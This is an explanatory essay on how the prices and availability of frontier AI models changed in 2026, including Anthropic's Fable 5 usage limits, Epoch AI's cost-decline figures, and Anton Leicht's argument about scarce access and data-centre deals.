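Anthropic was rationing its models before Fable existed. In August 2025, it added weekly limits that it expected to affect fewer than 5% of users. It did so partly because some subscribers were running its programming tool around the clock, according to a company email reprinted in AI Central's *Anthropic Raises its Prices*.

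Anthropic rationed Fable 5 more tightly. When it launched the model on June 9, 2026, it planned to include it in paid plans only until June 22. After that, subscribers would need usage credits unless the company had enough computing power to extend the offer, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. The US export-control order interrupted this plan. When Fable 5 returned on July 1, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it until July 7, a deadline later extended to July 19.

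From July 20, Anthropic permanently included Fable 5 in its Max and Team Premium plans, and subscribers could again use up to half their usage allowance on it. Pro subscribers got a one-time $100 credit. A job with 200,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens cost $4.50 with Fable 5, so the credit covered about 22 such jobs.

The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* reported that Max subscribers' regular limits also fell by a third on the same day, when a period of bonus usage ended. For example, a weekly allowance of 150 units, with up to 75 for Fable, would have dropped to 100 units, with up to 50 for Fable.

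Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, argued that competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol meant Anthropic could not leave Fable out of its subscriptions altogether, since few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without the company's best model. The timing supports this, since Sol went on general sale on July 9 and Anthropic announced the new terms within ten days. In tests by the company Artificial Analysis, Sol scored one point below Fable 5 and cost $1.04 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks*.

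Anthropic had the same number of chips after Sol's launch as before. Willison wondered whether the company would have to scale back training to serve its subscribers. Pro subscribers, who paid less, still had to buy credits.

### What a user saves by waiting

People who don't need the newest model gain quickly from falling prices. Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

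The same job costs $3.60 with Fable 5.2. After two quarters of price declines at that rate, the job would cost 28% as much (0.53 × 0.53), or about $1, with the cheapest model able to do it. A small business with 20 such jobs a month would pay about $20 instead of $72.

Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, and about half as fast two years later.

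| Age of the capability | Fall per quarter | Fall per year | Cost of the $3.60 job after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just reached | 66% | 75-fold | $0.42 |
| Average | 47% | 13-fold | $1.01 |
| Two years old | 32% | 4.7-fold | $1.66 |

Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge more for a new capability until competitors catch up, but Epoch AI did not test this explanation.

The slowdown also helps explain why the price in one example fell much faster than the average. In January 2025, an o3 model from OpenAI could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall by Epoch AI's calculation. A 13-fold annual fall would have cut the price only about 47-fold (13^1.5) in 18 months, to 0.6 cents a question.

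Few models could reach that score in January 2025, so the example probably covers the period when prices fall fastest. If the price fell 66% in each of six quarters, the total drop would be about 650-fold, but if the rate slowed steadily towards 32%, as it does on average, the total would be closer to 140-fold. The price of reaching the science test score therefore fell unusually far, even for a new capability. The example also ends just as a very cheap model came out. The average covers several tests and many scores, including old ones whose prices were already falling slowly.

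Real users save less than these figures imply. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* points out that Epoch AI's method assumes customers always switch to the cheapest adequate model, and most don't. The cheaper model may also be worse at tasks the test doesn't measure. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares Luna with GPT-5.5, the flagship OpenAI had launched 11 weeks earlier at five times the price. Luna won on nine of 23 benchmarks and lost on 14. On a test of finding information in very long texts, Luna scored 41.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.5%, so a lawyer searching a thousand pages of contracts would not have got the same service for a fifth of the price.

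Some of the fall in prices may not last. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr argued that prices have fallen partly because investors let labs subsidise their users. A lab's overall loss would not prove this, though, because the loss could come from research and training costs.

### Whether the newest capability costs more

Waiting for prices to fall doesn't help someone who needs the best model now, such as a programmer whose competitors already use it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of running the best available model on a test rose three- to 18-fold a year, while the cost of reaching a fixed score fell five- to tenfold a year.

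The price of computing a given amount of text can fall while the cost of the best answer rises, because better models do more computing on each question. If that price fell tenfold but a slightly better answer took 100 times as much computing, the best answer would cost ten times as much as before. Gundlach and colleagues warned that access to the best models might become concentrated among customers with large budgets. Their trend rests on only seven models, the ones that set new records on their science test.

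The cost of running the top-ranked AI model fell and then rose in 2026. In early February, Claude Opus 4.6 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and running the index's full set of tests on it cost $2,486 (The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then took the lead, and running the same tests on it cost $892 (The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). In June, Fable 5 moved ahead at a cost of $9,940, four times as much as Opus 4.6 and 11 times as much as Gemini.

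Anthropic's Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, the company's previous best public model, and outperformed it by 5.7%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. Customers also paid for requests that Fable's safety filters redirected to Opus 4.8.

Fable 5.1 cost more again in September, despite the price cut for rereading stored text. It averaged $3.69 per task, up from $3.14 for Fable 5, because its reasoning and answers cost more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026). The evidence suggests that new leading models tend to cost more per task, although Gemini was cheaper.

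The high price of the top models matters less if a cheaper model is nearly as good. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 matches Fable 5.1 on many tasks, and Opus 5.5 costs 60% less per token. Tunguz calculated in August that the six models handling most of the traffic on OpenRouter gave about 77% of the best model's performance for 2.5% of Fable 5's price. That performance is probably enough for translating a letter, but a model that nearly succeeds may be useless for finding a subtle fault in a large program.

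### Leicht's case for lasting scarcity

In 2026, soon after Anthropic and OpenAI had both restricted their best cybersecurity models, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Cut Off* that access to frontier AI would become scarce and selective. He expected three constraints to make one another worse.

When a lab is short of chips, serving a new customer takes computing power from someone else, so the lab has little reason to enter a new country or accept small buyers. Labs also fear misuse and distillation, so they check identities and limit what new accounts can do, which adds to the cost of each new customer. If other customers are already waiting, a lab can easily turn away one who needs expensive checks. Fear of theft also discourages labs from putting their models in poorly protected foreign data centres, which leaves them fewer places to find computing power.

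The US government can use its role in security reviews for other purposes. Leicht thinks it might withhold models to gain an advantage in trade talks, or require labs to serve American companies first. He compares such a requirement to the proposed GAIN Act, which would have given American buyers first refusal on American chips. The requirement would matter little if there were enough computing power for everyone, but in a shortage it could leave foreign customers with almost no access.

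Leicht expects new models to go first to US security agencies, then to trusted defenders and vetted companies. Ordinary users would get them months later through apps, with too few tokens to use them fully. He argues that greater efficiency will not prevent this, because although Mythos-level ability may soon be cheap, "Mythos 2" will not be cheaper than Mythos.

Prices since then have partly contradicted him. This table shows what the 200,000-token job would cost at each model's launch prices if every model used the same number of tokens.

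| Launch (2026) | Model | Price per million tokens read / written | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview, chosen organisations only | $25 / $125 | $11.25 |
| April | GPT-5.5 | $5 / $30 | $2.50 |
| June | Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | $4.50 |
| September | Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | $4.50, or less if it rereads stored text |
| November | Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $3.60 |

The price per token of Anthropic's top model has fallen 68% since Mythos Preview, contrary to Leicht's prediction, but few people could buy Mythos Preview. The same job costs 44% more with Fable 5.2 than with GPT-5.5, which anyone could use in May. The newer models can also use more tokens for the same task, as Fable 5.1 did.

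The supply of computing power has grown quickly. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power rose 2.6-fold. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter as in the second. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter.

Tom's Hardware reported in September that token use had risen more than 25-fold in a year and doubled in the latest month, as cheaper models encouraged people to use more AI. Dividing 25 by 4.6 exaggerates how far demand has outrun capacity, because small models handle much of the text and need far less computing per token.

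The computing shortage Leicht described is real, but since June it has mostly affected how much people can use the best models, not whether labs sell them. A Pro subscriber can still buy Fable 5.2 on the day it comes out, but will pay separately for every job once the launch offer ends. Leicht's forecast that many users would lack the tokens to use a frontier model well has held up better than his forecast that prices would rise.

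### Data centres in return for guaranteed access

Leicht proposes that American allies use the computing shortage to their advantage. A country would offer US companies cheap or guaranteed electricity for a data centre. In return, the companies would promise by contract to always supply frontier capabilities. If they broke the promise, the country could cut off the power, leaving them with an expensive data centre they couldn't use. The companies would therefore have a financial reason to lobby against any attempt by Washington to restrict access.

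The extra computing would be useful even if the guarantee failed, since every new data centre eases the shortage. But the guarantee looks weak, because a contract with a foreign government would not have let Anthropic ignore the export-control order that took Fable 5 off the market in June. Lobbying could perhaps have shortened the suspension, but not prevented it.

Cutting the power would also hurt the host. A data centre that could no longer run the newest model might still be running older ones for local hospitals and businesses, and other investors would notice how the country had treated this one. If the site held 5% of a lab's chips, the lab would lose 5% of its computing if it broke the contract, but honouring the contract could lead to prosecution at home. Leicht accepts that companies would want generous terms to take on this risk. Taxpayers or other electricity customers in the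 host country would have to pay for those terms.

The contract would also need careful wording, because a promise of "frontier capabilities" could mean access to Fable but not Mythos, or access for only a few thousand users at a price that local companies can't afford. A useful agreement would state how soon after the American launch the country gets each model, which safeguards apply, how many tokens it gets, and at what price. It would have to cover security too, because a lab will not store its best weights in a building that spies can enter. Countries without spare electricity have little to offer in exchange. Leicht himself wants allies to keep some ability to build models in case such deals fail.

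### When competition lowers prices and when it raises them

Competition between labs helps users most when the labs have spare chips. Suppose two labs with equally good models can each finish 100 jobs an hour, and customers want 150 jobs an hour in total. Each job costs $1 to run. Each lab has idle chips, so each gains by undercutting the other until the price is close to $1, and all customers are served.

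If customers want 300 jobs at that price, the labs can raise it until 100 jobs drop out and still fill every chip. A law firm that values an answer at $20 gets it, but a student who can pay only $3 may not. A third lab would ease the shortage if it brought unused chips or a model that finished more jobs per chip. If it rented chips from the same suppliers, it would only take computing from the first two labs. An existing lab can also ease the shortage by renting idle chips. Leicht reported that Anthropic was looking for space in less busy data centres, including one belonging to its rival xAI.

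Prices give some evidence that competition has helped so far. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a given score on a mathematics test fell 11.7-fold a year across all models, but only 4.7-fold among open-weight models, whose profit margins were already thin. They attribute part of the difference to closed labs accepting smaller margins. However, the error ranges overlap, and on the science test the rates were much closer, at 5.3-fold and 4.6-fold.

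Competition does less to keep the newest models accessible, because few companies sell one and chips are scarce. In July, Sol gave Anthropic's customers a good alternative, and Anthropic responded by keeping Fable 5 in its expensive plans. It could also have included a small weekly allowance of Fable in the Pro plan, as it did when it launched Fable 5.2. More people could then have used the model, but each Max subscriber would have had less of it, or Anthropic would have had fewer chips for everything else.
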